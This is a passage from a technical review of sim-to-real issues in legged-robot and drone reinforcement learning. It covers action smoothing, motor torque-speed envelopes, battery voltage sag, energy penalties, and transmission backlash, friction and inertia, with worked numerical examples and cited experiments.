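### What smoothness costs

CAPS approximately limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. With a constant of 2, a sensor error of 0.01 changes the command by at most 0.02. The same limit applies when the robot's state really changes by 0.01, for instance because it has begun to tip. A policy with a low constant therefore responds weakly to both sensor errors and small real changes, and it can't switch abruptly from full acceleration to full braking.

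Strong smoothing can prevent a robot from doing its task. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), which compares ways to refine a robot arm's policy, a heavily weighted version of CAPS made the motion very smooth, but the robot completed an assembly task in only 73% of 150 trials.

Later methods try to smooth only where it does no harm:

- Grad-CAPS penalizes a change in the rate at which the command changes, so a steady ramp costs nothing while a zigzag costs a lot. In *Athena-WBC* it reduced the high-frequency measure to 0.007, against 0.011 for CAPS, although CAPS followed the motions more accurately overall. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the method and reports better tracking than CAPS in two tests of precise command sequences.
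- L2C2 compares commands only between states that lie close to the robot's actual path from one step to the next, so the policy can still behave very differently elsewhere. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the original version often smoothed too little. They revised it and report smoother, more energy-efficient walking on a real four-legged robot, which also coped better with sudden changes in the requested speed.
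- LipsNet builds the limit into the network itself and adjusts it to the situation. Kobayashi and Yamanaka point out that this takes extra computation for every command, which can be a problem on a robot's small onboard computer.

A low-pass filter on the policy's output removes rapid changes without any retraining, but it also delays the useful part of the signal. If a policy runs at 50 Hz, the fastest possible jitter is at 25 Hz. A first-order filter with a 4 Hz cutoff removes about 84% of that jitter and delays slow changes by about 40 ms, or two policy decisions.

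A policy trained without that delay may not tolerate it. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy in their simple goal-tracking task, some caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. A policy can be trained with the filter in place, but it then needs a history of past states to account for the delay. Mysore and colleagues got this to work on simple tasks but not on the drone.

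## Torque that falls with speed

A policy's commands can be smooth and still exceed the torque the motor can produce at high speed. The available torque depends on how much of the supply voltage is left after subtracting the back-EMF.

### From voltage to torque

Part of the supply voltage pushes current through the resistance of the windings, and the rest cancels the back-EMF. While the current is steady, the balance is:

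V = iR + Kω

Here V is the supply voltage, i the current, R the resistance, ω the motor's speed and K its torque constant. Each ampere produces K newton-metres of torque and, in SI units, each radian per second generates K volts of back-EMF. The complete equation has another term for changes in current, which Shin and colleagues neglect. Bench tests that measure torque at a series of steady speeds also leave it out.

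Since torque is Ki, the balance becomes a straight line of torque against speed:

τ = (K/R)(V − Kω)

The stall torque is therefore KV/R, and the no-load speed is V/K.

Suppose a small motor has a 40 V supply, a resistance of 0.4 ohms and a K of 0.1. Its stall torque is 10 N·m and its no-load speed is 400 radians per second. Stalling at full voltage would take 100 A, which could quickly overheat the windings, so the electronics limit the current to, say, 40 A. MuJoCo's note on its DC motor component combines the two limits in one formula:

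τ = clip((K/R)(V − Kω), ±K i_max)

The motor can now deliver 4 N·m up to a corner speed of 240 radians per second, where the resistance takes 16 V and the back-EMF takes the other 24 V. Above that speed, the available torque falls linearly to zero at 400 radians per second.

### From motor to joint

A 10:1 gearbox multiplies torque by 10 and divides speed by 10. Without losses, the joint gets 40 N·m up to 24 radians per second and no torque at 40 radians per second. NVIDIA's guide to converting datasheet values also multiplies the torque by the gearbox's efficiency, so 90% efficiency would leave 36 N·m. A higher ratio gives more torque but no more power. At 20:1, the joint gets 80 N·m, but only up to 12 radians per second.

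The conversion is less simple when one motor's speed depends on two joints. KAIST Hound, the four-legged robot that Shin and colleagues used, has its hip and knee motors in one unit, and turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox. From their equations, the knee motor's speed is the knee's speed times its gear ratio, plus the hip's speed. Separate joint limits can't capture this dependence, so Shin and colleagues convert the joint speeds and torques to motor speeds and torques, apply the limit there, and convert the result back.

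### The power that a rectangle adds

A simulator with one torque limit and one speed limit would let the example joint produce 40 N·m at every speed up to 40 radians per second.

| Joint speed | Torque the motor can deliver | Torque the rectangle allows | Voltage needed for 40 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rad/s | 40 N·m | 40 N·m | 40 V |
| 32 rad/s | 20 N·m | 40 N·m | 48 V |
| 36 rad/s | 10 N·m | 40 N·m | 52 V |
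| 40 rad/s | 0 N·m | 40 N·m | 56 V |

The real joint's mechanical power peaks at 960 watts, at the corner speed. The rectangle allows 1,600 watts at 40 radians per second, which is all the power a 40 V supply can provide at 40 A. The joint could not reach this output because the windings would turn another 640 watts into heat.

Only a fifth of the rectangle's area represents combinations of torque and speed that the motor cannot produce, but that fifth includes the highest speeds, and a reward for running fast pushes the joints toward it.

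The error is larger if the engineer uses the stall torque as the torque limit. *Joint, velocity and torque limits*, a page in the manual for the robot planning library PlaCo, tells users to enter the stall torque as the effort limit in the robot's URDF file and the no-load speed as the velocity limit. PlaCo can use these numbers to restrict torque according to speed. A simulator that treats them as independent limits allows full stall torque at no-load speed, which is four times the motor's maximum power. With a straight torque-speed line, the motor reaches its maximum power at half the stall torque and half the no-load speed.

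Fast robots reach these limits. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid whose leg joints have a peak torque of 330 N·m and a no-load speed of 19.15 radians per second. A lightened version ran 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hip and knee joints that swing the legs forward and back worked at about 99% of their torque limits.

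When Huang and colleagues relaxed the limits in simulation, the robot could run faster. The real robot would need stronger motors to run that fast. The team also needed an energy penalty to keep joint power within what the motors could supply.

Running at the limit leaves little torque to recover from a disturbance. In simulation, their policy recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

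### More torque for braking

Because the back-EMF adds to the supply voltage during braking, a motor can brake harder than it can accelerate at the same speed. The documentation of the Newton physics engine gives a limit for each direction:

highest torque = min(τ₀(1 − v/v₀), τ_max)

lowest torque = max(τ₀(−1 − v/v₀), −τ_max)

Here v is the joint's speed, v₀ is its no-load speed (40 radians per second for the example joint), τ₀ is its stall torque (100 N·m) and τ_max is the cap set by the current limit (40 N·m). At 32 radians per second, the motor can apply at most 20 N·m to speed the joint up but the full 40 N·m to slow it down.

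Braking at that speed and torque absorbs 1,280 watts. The windings turn half of it into heat, and the rest flows back to the battery. Shin and colleagues charged Hound's motor battery to 81 V, below its maximum of 84 V, to leave room for this reverse current.

Hound used the wider braking region. At 6.5 m/s, the measured torque and speed of its knee motor followed the sloping edge of that region just after the foot landed. A simulator that also applied the accelerating limit to braking would have cut some of this torque.

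Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modeled braking differently in *OmniXtreme*, where they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do flips and breakdancing. They set separate peak torques for driving and braking, but made both fall to zero at top speed. This limit is much stricter than Newton's formula when a joint has to brake from high speed.

### Magnetic saturation

The straight line assumes that torque is proportional to current. Most of these motors have iron cores, and iron can carry only so much magnetic flux. As the core saturates at high current, each extra ampere adds less torque.

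Shin and colleagues set Hound's peak torque at the point where the motor deviates from proportionality by 20%. They describe it as a recommended limit to keep the windings from burning out, so the motor can physically exceed it.

Saturation also lowers the corner speed. If the example motor produces 20% less torque than its constant predicts, it needs 50 A to reach 4 N·m. The voltage drop across the resistance then rises from 16 V to 20 V, which lowers the joint's corner speed from 24 to 20 radians per second. The heat in the windings rises from 640 to 1,000 watts.

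There are two ways to make simulated and real torque agree. Shin and colleagues measured torque against current and had the real robot send extra current to make up for the loss. Tao and colleagues, who built the fast four-legged robot BlackPanther2, reduced the torque in the simulator instead:

τ_output = τ_c (1 − α |τ_c| / τ_m)

Here τ_c is the commanded torque, τ_m the maximum, and α a constant they fitted to measurements. If α were 0.2, a command for 40 N·m on the example joint would produce 32 N·m, and a command for 20 N·m would produce 18 N·m.

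### KAIST Hound on the treadmill

In 2023, Shin and colleagues tested on hardware the effect of omitting the torque-speed envelope from training. They trained one policy in a simulator that clipped every torque to the envelope and another without clipping. Both reached 6.5 m/s in simulation.

They then ran both policies on a treadmill, raising the speed by 0.5 m/s at a time and counting a speed as reached if the robot kept up for 10 seconds. The policy trained with the envelope reached 6.5 m/s, and at 7 m/s the robot drifted backward until its feet left the treadmill. The policy trained without the envelope reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s.

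Two other changes mattered less. The robot reached 6.0 m/s without a reward for a symmetrical gait, which spreads the work across the legs, and 5.5 m/s with its original, heavier feet. Shin and colleagues report only the best speed for each version, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the envelope changed the result by four steps of the test.

They also compared each policy's reward in simulation with its reward on the robot. Above 3.5 m/s, the gap stopped growing for the policy trained with the envelope, but for the policy trained without it, the gap kept growing until the robot fell. In simulation, the policy trained without the envelope began to use torque outside it at about 3.5 m/s, which supports the idea that the missing limit caused the failure.

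With the first policy, Hound also ran 100 m on an outdoor athletics track in 19.87 seconds, reaching an estimated 5.9 m/s. It completed all nine attempts without falling. Shin and colleagues suspect that the track's softer surface made it slower than on the treadmill.

### Why the policy stopped asking for impossible torque

Clipping alone does not discourage a policy from commanding torques outside the envelope. Suppose one of Hound's joints can deliver 25 N·m at its current speed. With a Kp of 50 N·m per radian, and ignoring damping, a target half a radian from the joint's current position produces a command of 25 N·m, and a target a full radian away produces a command of 50 N·m. After clipping, both give 25 N·m, so the motion is the same. The torque penalty is also the same because it applies to the clipped torque.

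But the training reward also penalized abrupt changes in the target angle by subtracting 2.5 times the squared change, which is 0.625 for the half-radian move and 2.5 for the full radian. Without clipping, the larger move would double the torque, which might be worth the extra penalty. With clipping, it incurs four times the penalty but produces no more torque than the smaller move.

Shin and colleagues checked this by counting the infeasible commands among the 160,000 torque commands in each round of training. Across four random seeds, the share outside the envelope rose as the target speeds increased, but it settled at a much lower level with clipping than without. The smoothness penalty was also necessary because a controller trained without it made the real robot vibrate.

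### The second voltage in a brushless motor

Most legged robots use brushless motors, whose electronics control current along two axes that rotate with the rotor. Current on the q-axis produces torque, while the d-axis lines up with the field of the rotor's magnets. Many controllers keep the d-axis current at zero, and simpler models then assume that the d-axis needs no voltage either.

Tao and colleagues point out that it does need voltage when the motor turns under load:

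v_d = −N ω L i_q

v_q = R i_q + N ω ψ

N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, L the winding's inductance on the q-axis, ψ the strength of the magnets' flux and i_q the current that produces torque. The electronics have to supply both voltages together, so the limit applies to their combined size:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 V_bus / √3)²

V_bus is the supply voltage, the factor √3 comes from the three-phase wiring, and 0.95 is a safety margin. BlackPanther2's 60 V supply provides 32.9 V for v_d and v_q combined. At high speed and high current, v_d uses more of this voltage, which leaves less for producing torque.

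The effect can be large. Suppose the example motor needs a d-axis voltage of 0.002 times its speed times its current, and the combined voltage is limited to 40 V. The joint's corner speed then falls from 24 to 20.5 radians per second. The joint can deliver 32 N·m instead of 40 at 24 radians per second, and 16 N·m instead of 20 at 32 radians per second. The no-load speed stays the same because the d-axis voltage is zero when there is no current.

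The d-axis voltage also weakens braking at high speed. In the straight-line model, the supply could drive a braking current of 200 A at 40 radians per second if the electronics could carry it. With v_d included, the limit is 40 A. As the joint slows to 32 radians per second, the limit rises to 61 A.

*VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this pattern of weak braking that strengthens as the joint slows. Planners often treat braking strength as constant, so their plans may require a fast joint to stop sooner than it can. In the paper's experiments on a wheeled, four-legged robot, such infeasible commands could cause vibration or failure near the limits of a joint's range. Restricting the commands to what the voltage allowed reduced the vibration.

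These equations apply to motors whose controllers keep the d-axis current at zero. A controller can also use d-axis current to weaken the magnets' field, which reduces the back-EMF and lets the motor turn faster than its usual no-load speed. The envelope would be too strict for such a motor. Tao and colleagues suggest field weakening as a way to make BlackPanther2 faster without new hardware.

### BlackPanther2

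Tao and colleagues trained BlackPanther2 with the two-axis voltage limit and the saturation correction. The robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s on outdoor concrete, where it ran 100 m in 11.67 seconds. During the outdoor run, the measured torques and speeds stayed close to the simulated ones even near the motors' limits, which is direct evidence that the model describes the motors well.

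They measured the benefit of the refined model by training other policies with simpler limits. They also varied how they chose target speeds during training. Their adaptive method kept each new target within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, while uniform sampling drew it from the full range. The table gives the top speeds.

| Limits during training | Adaptive targets | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|
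| Refined envelope | 12.4 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| Straight torque-speed line | 11.7 m/s | not reported |
| Rectangle | 11.0 m/s | 9.4 m/s |

These speeds come from a second simulator, MuJoCo, not from the robot. Replacing the rectangle with the refined envelope added 1.4 m/s with adaptive targets and 1.6 m/s with uniform ones, so it helped with both methods of choosing targets. With adaptive targets, half of the improvement came from the straight line and half from the remaining refinements.

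The test may favor the refined model. If the limits in MuJoCo came from that model, its policy was tested under the limits it trained with, while the others were not. The comparison would then show how much performance a policy loses by training with the wrong envelope, assuming the refined one is right. The outdoor measurements support that assumption, but only running the simpler policies on the robot would show how much speed they lose in practice.

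### Flips on a real humanoid

Wang and colleagues did compare policies on hardware, though less precisely. They first trained a policy to imitate recorded motions, then used a simulator with motor limits and friction to train a second network to correct the policy's commands. On the real G1, flips went from unstable to stable. Breakdancing remained unstable, and other acrobatic moves, which had consistently failed, could be performed but were unstable. Those motions also needed training under more varied conditions, and the acrobatic moves needed a penalty on hard braking as well.

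The result for flips fits the theory, since a flip needs high torque at high speed. But the policy without motor limits had no second round of training, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues give only ratings for this comparison, without the number of attempts, though they report 53 successful flips in 55 attempts for the complete system.

### A rectangle inside the envelope

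The simple rectangle of constant torque and speed limits can still exclude impossible torque if it is small enough. Chen and colleagues used this approach for the Booster T1, setting the limits at the bend in each torque-speed curve. The hip joint that swings the leg forward and back got limits of 45 N·m and 16.76 radians per second. The other hip joints and the waist got 25 N·m and 12.57 radians per second.

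For the example joint, this method gives 40 N·m up to 24 radians per second. The rectangle includes the motor's peak power of 960 watts, which occurs at the corner. But it excludes speeds between 24 and 40 radians per second, where the motor could still deliver some torque. A running robot may need those speeds to swing a leg forward, since a leg in the air moves fast against little load. The rectangle also excludes strong braking from those speeds.

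An impact can push a real joint past the speed limit too. If the simulator holds the joint at the limit, it applies a braking force that the motor didn't produce.

The rectangle in Tao and colleagues' test reduced speed because it allowed too much torque during training. A rectangle with its corner at the knee of the torque-speed curve can also reduce speed, because it allows too little torque at high joint speeds. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their limits with a full envelope, so the size of that loss on the T1 is unknown. The T1 ran at up to 2.0 m/s with hip and knee movements similar to those in simulation, so the excluded region may not matter at that speed.

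Strict limits can also be a safety measure. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a legged robot that turns its body in flight by moving its legs. The legs carry almost no load during this motion and could move extremely fast, so the researchers trained the skill with a no-load speed below the manufacturer's figure.

A rectangular limit with its corner at the knee of the torque-speed curve is safe only at the supply voltage the engineer used to measure the curve. If the example motor's supply drops from 40 V to 36 V, the joint's corner speed falls from 24 to 20 radians per second. At 24 radians per second, the rectangle still allows 40 N·m, but the motor can deliver only 30 N·m.

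## Limits of the power supply and battery

A joint's torque-speed envelope depends on its supply voltage, which sags when the motors on a shared battery draw current. The torque and speed available to one joint therefore depend on how much current the others draw. A simulator that checks each joint separately misses this, even if every joint's envelope is accurate.

### Eight joints on one battery

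The simplest battery model is an ideal voltage source in series with a resistor:

V = V_oc − I R_b

V is the voltage that reaches the motors, I is the total current from the battery, and R_b is the battery's internal resistance. V_oc is the open-circuit voltage, the battery's voltage when no current flows.

Suppose a robot has several copies of the example joint from the previous section, and its battery has an open-circuit voltage of 40 V and an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms. At each joint, one ampere of motor current produces 1 N·m of torque, and each radian per second of joint speed generates 1 V of back-EMF. The motor windings have a resistance of 0.4 ohms.

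A jump requires 20 N·m from each of eight joints at 24 radians per second. With a steady 40 V supply, the envelope allows 40 N·m at that speed, so every joint is within its own limit. But each motor needs 640 watts (20 A at 32 V), so the eight together need 5,120 watts. This battery can't supply that much at any current, because its output, I(V_oc − I R_b), peaks at 4,000 watts, when the current is 200 A and half the voltage drops inside the battery.

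To find what the joints can deliver, set the battery's voltage equal to the voltage each motor needs. If n joints turn at 24 radians per second and each draws a current i:

40 − 0.1 n i = 24 + 0.4 i

| Joints working at 24 rad/s | Battery voltage | Battery current | Torque per joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 V | 32 A | 32.0 N·m |
| 4 | 32.0 V | 80 A | 20.0 N·m |
| 8 | 29.3 V | 107 A | 13.3 N·m |
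| 12 | 28.0 V | 120 A | 10.0 N·m |

Four joints can just manage the 20 N·m that the jump requires, and eight fall short by a third.

Electronics often cap the total current or power at a lower level to protect the battery and wiring. With a cap of 80 A, the eight joints in the example would get 11.2 N·m each. A cap on total power can also limit how hard a robot arm throws.

### How sag changes the envelope

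When the battery's voltage falls from 40 V to 32 V, every motor on it loses 20% of its no-load speed, so the example joint's falls from 40 to 32 radians per second. Its corner speed, the highest speed at which it can deliver its full 40 N·m, falls by a third, from 24 to 16 radians per second, because the windings still need 16 V to carry 40 A.

Battery sag also lowers the top speed of joints that do little work. When four joints push hard enough to pull the battery down to 32 V, a fifth joint that swings a light limb can't accelerate past 32 radians per second. Below 16 radians per second, the sag doesn't reduce torque.

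The open-circuit voltage also falls as the battery discharges. If it drops by 10%, from 40 V to 36 V, the torque that each of the four joints in the example can deliver at 24 radians per second falls by a quarter, from 20 N·m to 15 N·m. The battery's peak power falls by 19%, to 3,240 watts.

A 20-second training episode is too short to show much of this decline. If every episode starts with a full battery, the policy never trains with a nearly empty one, so engineers have to vary the starting charge.

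### Voltage sag on real humanoids

In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a PM-01 humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. During the jump up, the joints' combined mechanical power peaked at an estimated 2.11 kW, and the battery voltage fell from a nominal 51 V to as low as 34.7 V. At that voltage, each motor's no-load speed is about a third lower than at 51 V.

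Their simulator computes a target voltage by adding up the absolute torques of all joints and subtracting 0.0375 V from the nominal voltage for each newton-metre, down to a minimum of 30 V. The simulated voltage approaches this target with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The simulator then scales every motor's stall torque and no-load speed by the ratio of the current voltage to the nominal one. Training also varied the voltage drop per newton-metre between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value, and the reward penalized voltages below 40 V.

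Before Ongan and colleagues added the battery model, the jump drew so much current that the robot browned out (the voltage fell too low to keep it running). With the model and the penalty, the robot never browned out in hardware trials, and it completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. They don't report how often it browned out before, or whether the model alone would have been enough.

Summed torque is only a rough measure of battery load. The example joint draws 640 watts holding 40 N·m at rest and 1,600 watts delivering the same torque at 24 radians per second, but a model based on torque predicts the same voltage sag for both. Ongan and colleagues tuned their model to match voltage recordings from real jumps, so it may be less accurate for slower motions.

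The wiring can lower the voltage further. *Rhoban Football Club* (2019), by a team that builds small soccer-playing humanoids, describes legs with six motors each, powered in a single chain. During fast motions, the last motor in a leg received up to 4 V less than the first. With a three-cell battery, that left only about 8 V at the ankle. The team switched to a four-cell battery, whose 16 V exceeded the motors' specified range, and credited the higher voltage with much of the improvement in the robot's kick.

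### Boston Dynamics' Spot

Shared power may also explain an error that remained after Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to data from Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, they first trained a policy with default settings and recorded it on the robot. They then searched for simulator settings that made the same policy behave similarly in simulation.

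Miller and colleagues compared distributions from the simulated and real robots, meaning how often each combination of joint angles, joint speeds and policy commands occurred, regardless of when. They did this because comparing the motions moment by moment works poorly, as small errors build up until the two robots are in quite different states. Restarting the simulator at each recorded state would avoid this, but Spot's sensors don't directly measure everything needed, such as body height.

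They used two measures of the difference:

- Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated joint speed were 1 radian per second too high and nothing else differed, the distance would be 1.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps both sets of data into a space with more dimensions and measures the distance between their averages there.

For the recordings, the robot performed each of four command sequences five times: running forward at up to 4 m/s, moving at moderate speed in each direction, random commands, and commands from a person. A search algorithm called CMA-ES then tried to minimize the overall score, a weighted average across the sequences. It tested ten sets of parameters per round for 100 rounds, drawing each new set from a distribution that it shifted toward the best sets so far.

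| Parameter | Starting value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Hip friction | 0 N·m | 0.008 N·m |
| Knee friction | 0 N·m | 0.180 N·m |
| Maximum torque | 70 N·m | 97.00 N·m |
| Minimum torque | −70 N·m | −108.79 N·m |
| Maximum speed | 20 rad/s | 25.03 rad/s |
| Minimum speed | −20 rad/s | −22.22 rad/s |
| Speed where positive torque starts to fall | 0 rad/s | 9.48 rad/s |
| Speed where negative torque starts to fall | 0 rad/s | −8.32 rad/s |

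The torque and speed values describe the knee, which a lead screw drives. The hips kept constant torque limits.

After one round of fitting and retraining, Spot's top speed on hardware rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. The robot could also run with a gait that lifts all four feet off the ground at once, which had failed before. Elsewhere, the paper gives the baseline policy's top sustained speed as 3.7 m/s, so the improvement is 37% or 41%, depending on which baseline is used. Spot's default controller reaches 1.6 m/s. Miller and colleagues also made minor changes to the reward weights when retraining and fitted friction together with the torque-speed curve, so the results don't show how much the curve contributed.

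The real robot still swung its legs more slowly than the simulated one because its knees struggled to produce negative torque during the swing. This happened with both the baseline and the new policy, though it disturbed the new one less. Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to power distribution limits missing from their simulator.

That is plausible because the fitted curve allows each knee to produce up to about 980 watts of mechanical power, and all four to do so at once, for a total of 3.9 kW before losses. But Miller and colleagues report no measurements of battery voltage or current that would confirm the cause. The fitted curve may also include some average sag, since the data came from a robot running on its own battery. Even so, a fixed curve can't shrink when several joints work hard and recover when they stop.

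### Battery voltage in drone racing

A drone's four motors all work hard at once, so a low battery directly reduces its thrust. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, used a 38-gram Crazyflie to test policies that account for this. Their simulated battery loses voltage gradually with use and temporarily under load. In their fitted motor model, rotor speed at full power is proportional to voltage raised to the power 0.802, so a drop from 4.2 to 3.7 V slows the rotors by about 10%. Thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed, so the drone loses about 18% of its maximum thrust.

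The drone's flight controller compensates for low battery voltage by applying a larger share of it to the motors, but it cannot compensate further once a motor is at full power. The default settings limit thrust commands to leave a margin. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues raised this limit by 25% and gave one policy a smoothed reading of the battery voltage. They flew the drone in a circle at 3.84 m/s and around a racecourse for 20 laps.

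| Policy | Error on the circle | Time for 20 laps |
|---|---|---|
| Default thrust limit | 14.26 cm | 106.22 s |
| Higher limit | 8.53 cm | 99.76 s |
| Higher limit and voltage reading | 7.23 cm | 95.24 s |

With the higher limit, adding the voltage reading reduced the error by 15.3% and the race time by 4.5%. More than half of the total improvement in each test came from the higher limit. But at 4.08 m/s, the policy with the higher limit and no voltage reading tracked the circle worse than the default policy.

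All three policies trained with the simulated battery, so the experiment measures the value of extra thrust and of knowing the voltage, but not how much worse a policy would fly if it trained without a battery model.

A policy can also infer the battery's condition. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing drone that estimates its own maximum rotor speed in flight. As an over-discharged battery weakened, the drone adjusted its path and still completed all five laps.

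### Energy as a missing cost

Even when a battery can supply the power for a motion, the energy it uses shortens the robot's working time, although heat often stops a legged robot first, according to Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. Engineers usually compare the efficiency of gaits by their cost of transport:

CoT = E / (M g d)

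Cost of transport is E/(Mgd), where E is the energy used, M the robot's mass, g gravitational acceleration and d the distance traveled. It has no units. A 15 kg robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 uses about 74 joules per metre.

Researchers define E in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, add up the absolute value of torque times speed at every joint. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the signed values, so braking at one joint cancels some of the work at another, as if the robot could recover all the energy from braking.

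Neither definition includes heat in the windings, which a motor produces even when it holds a joint still. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses a training penalty that combines positive joint power with squared torque to account for this heat. The researchers checked the penalty against power measured from the voltage and current of a real robot's battery. In 47 of 52 comparisons between two policies at the same commanded speed, the policy with the higher penalty also used more measured power.

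### How an energy term changes the gait

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed how much an energy term can influence which gait a policy learns in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They rewarded a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, for moving at a target speed and subtracted a penalty on torque times joint speed. The reward didn't specify a gait.

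The policies Fu and colleagues trained at 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 m/s learned to walk, trot and bounce, respectively, and the real robot's feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. Without the energy term, the simulated robot made rapid tapping steps, which they say could burn out real motors. Even with the energy term, all ten policies trained on flat ground learned unstable gaits. A single policy trained from scratch for all speeds learned only to walk and trot.

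In simulation, the walking policy used 65% less energy per metre than a conventional controller with a preset gait. The saving was 47% for trotting and 3% for bouncing.

The most energy-efficient gait depends on speed. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation* compares four fixed gaits and finds that trotting uses the least energy at 0.5 and 1 m/s, while pronking, in which all four legs push off together, uses the least at 1.5 and 2 m/s. A controller that adapted its gait used 15 to 21% less energy than the best fixed gait at each speed. In *16 Ways to Gallop*, Alqaham, Cheng and Gan (2025) optimized galloping on a model of the A1 and found that the most efficient gallop has no airborne phase at lower speeds and two per stride at higher speeds.

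An energy limit also changes how humanoids walk. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the small humanoid BRUCE under such a limit, and the robot learned to walk with straighter knees and lighter steps. It used less than half the energy of a policy trained with standard PPO. Straighter legs save energy because a bent knee needs torque just to hold the body up.

Kordos and colleagues isolated the effect of an energy term on a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, by training 12 policies with it and 12 without. Without the term, the robot learned a bounding gait with a cost of transport of 1.18 on flat ground in simulation. With it, the robot trotted and its cost of transport was 76% lower, at 0.28, but it couldn't handle terrain quite as difficult. When the researchers also removed the policy's map of the terrain ahead, the robot covered too little distance for them to calculate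 a cost of transport.

An energy term doesn't replace limits on the actuators. Kordos and colleagues also trained policies with the energy term but without limits on quantities such as torque, joint speed and acceleration. These policies exploited the simulator by exceeding the limits. For the worst combination of joint and limit, they did so in 53.4% of time steps, compared with 0.5% when training included the limits. They also had the highest cost of transport in the comparison, at 1.53.

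## Backlash, friction and flexibility between motor and joint

A torque command passes through the drive electronics, motor and gears before the joint moves. The electronics may not respond to very small commands. The gears have gaps between their teeth, rub against each other and bend, and the motor's rotor resists changes in speed. Many simulators apply the commanded torque directly to a rigid joint without friction, so even the smallest command moves it immediately.

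### Free play and bending

Backlash is free play in the transmission, which lets the motor turn a little before the joint moves. According to MuJoCo's modeling guide, an outside force can also turn the joint a little before the motor moves. Compliance is the bending of gears, shafts and links under load.

One formula describes both. Let δ be the motor's angle divided by the gear ratio, minus the joint's angle. If b is the total free play and k the stiffness of the transmission, the torque that reaches the joint is:

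T = k(δ − b/2) when δ is above b/2

T = 0 when δ is between −b/2 and b/2

T = k(δ + b/2) when δ is below −b/2

Without free play, this is an ordinary spring, T = kδ.

The longer the limb, the farther a given amount of free play at the joint moves its end. One degree of free play at the hip of a 0.6 m leg moves the foot about 10 mm (0.6 m × 0.0175 rad). If a policy lifts the foot by only 10 mm in simulation, the real foot may drag.

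Free play also adds up along a chain of joints. Tian, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot*, found that their simulator overestimated how high the front feet lifted. They added passive joints, each with 4° of rotation, where the front and back legs connect to the body. The simulated foot paths then matched the real ones more closely. They didn't compare policies, so the result doesn't show how much worse a policy would walk without the passive joints.

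Joint flexibility also moves the foot. If the joint's stiffness is 500 N·m per radian, a torque of 20 N·m bends it by 0.04 radians, which moves the end of the same leg by 24 mm. A limb with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² would also vibrate on that joint at about 11 Hz. A 50 Hz policy can excite this vibration because its jitter can reach 25 Hz. A rigid simulated joint doesn't vibrate this way.

### The rotor's inertia

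When a joint turns at speed v, a motor behind a gear ratio of N turns at Nv. If the rotor's inertia is J_r, its kinetic energy is ½J_r(Nv)², so at the joint it acts like an inertia of:

J = N² J_r

Engineers call this reflected inertia, or armature. A rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 0.01 kg·m² through a 10:1 gearbox and 0.04 kg·m² through a 20:1 one. With the 99:1 gear ratio of the servo in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), the same rotor would add 0.98 kg·m², about ten times the inertia of the limb in the previous example.

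If a simulator omits the 0.04 kg·m² of inertia reflected through a 20:1 gearbox, a torque of 10 N·m accelerates a 0.1 kg·m² limb at 100 rad/s² instead of 71. A policy can then reverse the simulated limb faster than the real motor could. Chen and colleagues calculated reflected inertia for the Booster T1's joints and included it in training, citing earlier work that found it can significantly affect how well humanoid policies transfer to real robots.

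The MuJoCo guide represents backlash with two joints in series, where the motor drives the first and the second moves freely within a small range. The first joint needs the rotor's reflected inertia, because otherwise the two joints could accelerate in opposite directions without any resistance and the equations of motion would have no unique solution.

### Static friction and deadband

Friction in a gearbox is usually highest at rest. It drops once the joint starts to move, then rises again with speed as the lubricant resists. This pattern is the Stribeck curve. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, write it as the largest friction torque available at speed v:

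F(v) = K_c + K_v |v| + K_s e^(−|v/v_s|^α)

K_c is the constant friction, K_v sets the part that grows with speed, and K_s is the extra friction at rest. The speed v_s and the exponent α determine how quickly the extra friction fades as speed rises. With K_c = 0.6 N·m and K_s = 0.4 N·m, friction is 1 N·m at rest and falls toward 0.6 N·m as the joint starts to move.

F(v) is an upper limit because friction only opposes motion. At each time step, the simulation calculates the torque that would bring the joint to rest by the end of the step and applies that torque, up to F(v). A joint at rest stays at rest until the other torques on it add up to more than F(v).

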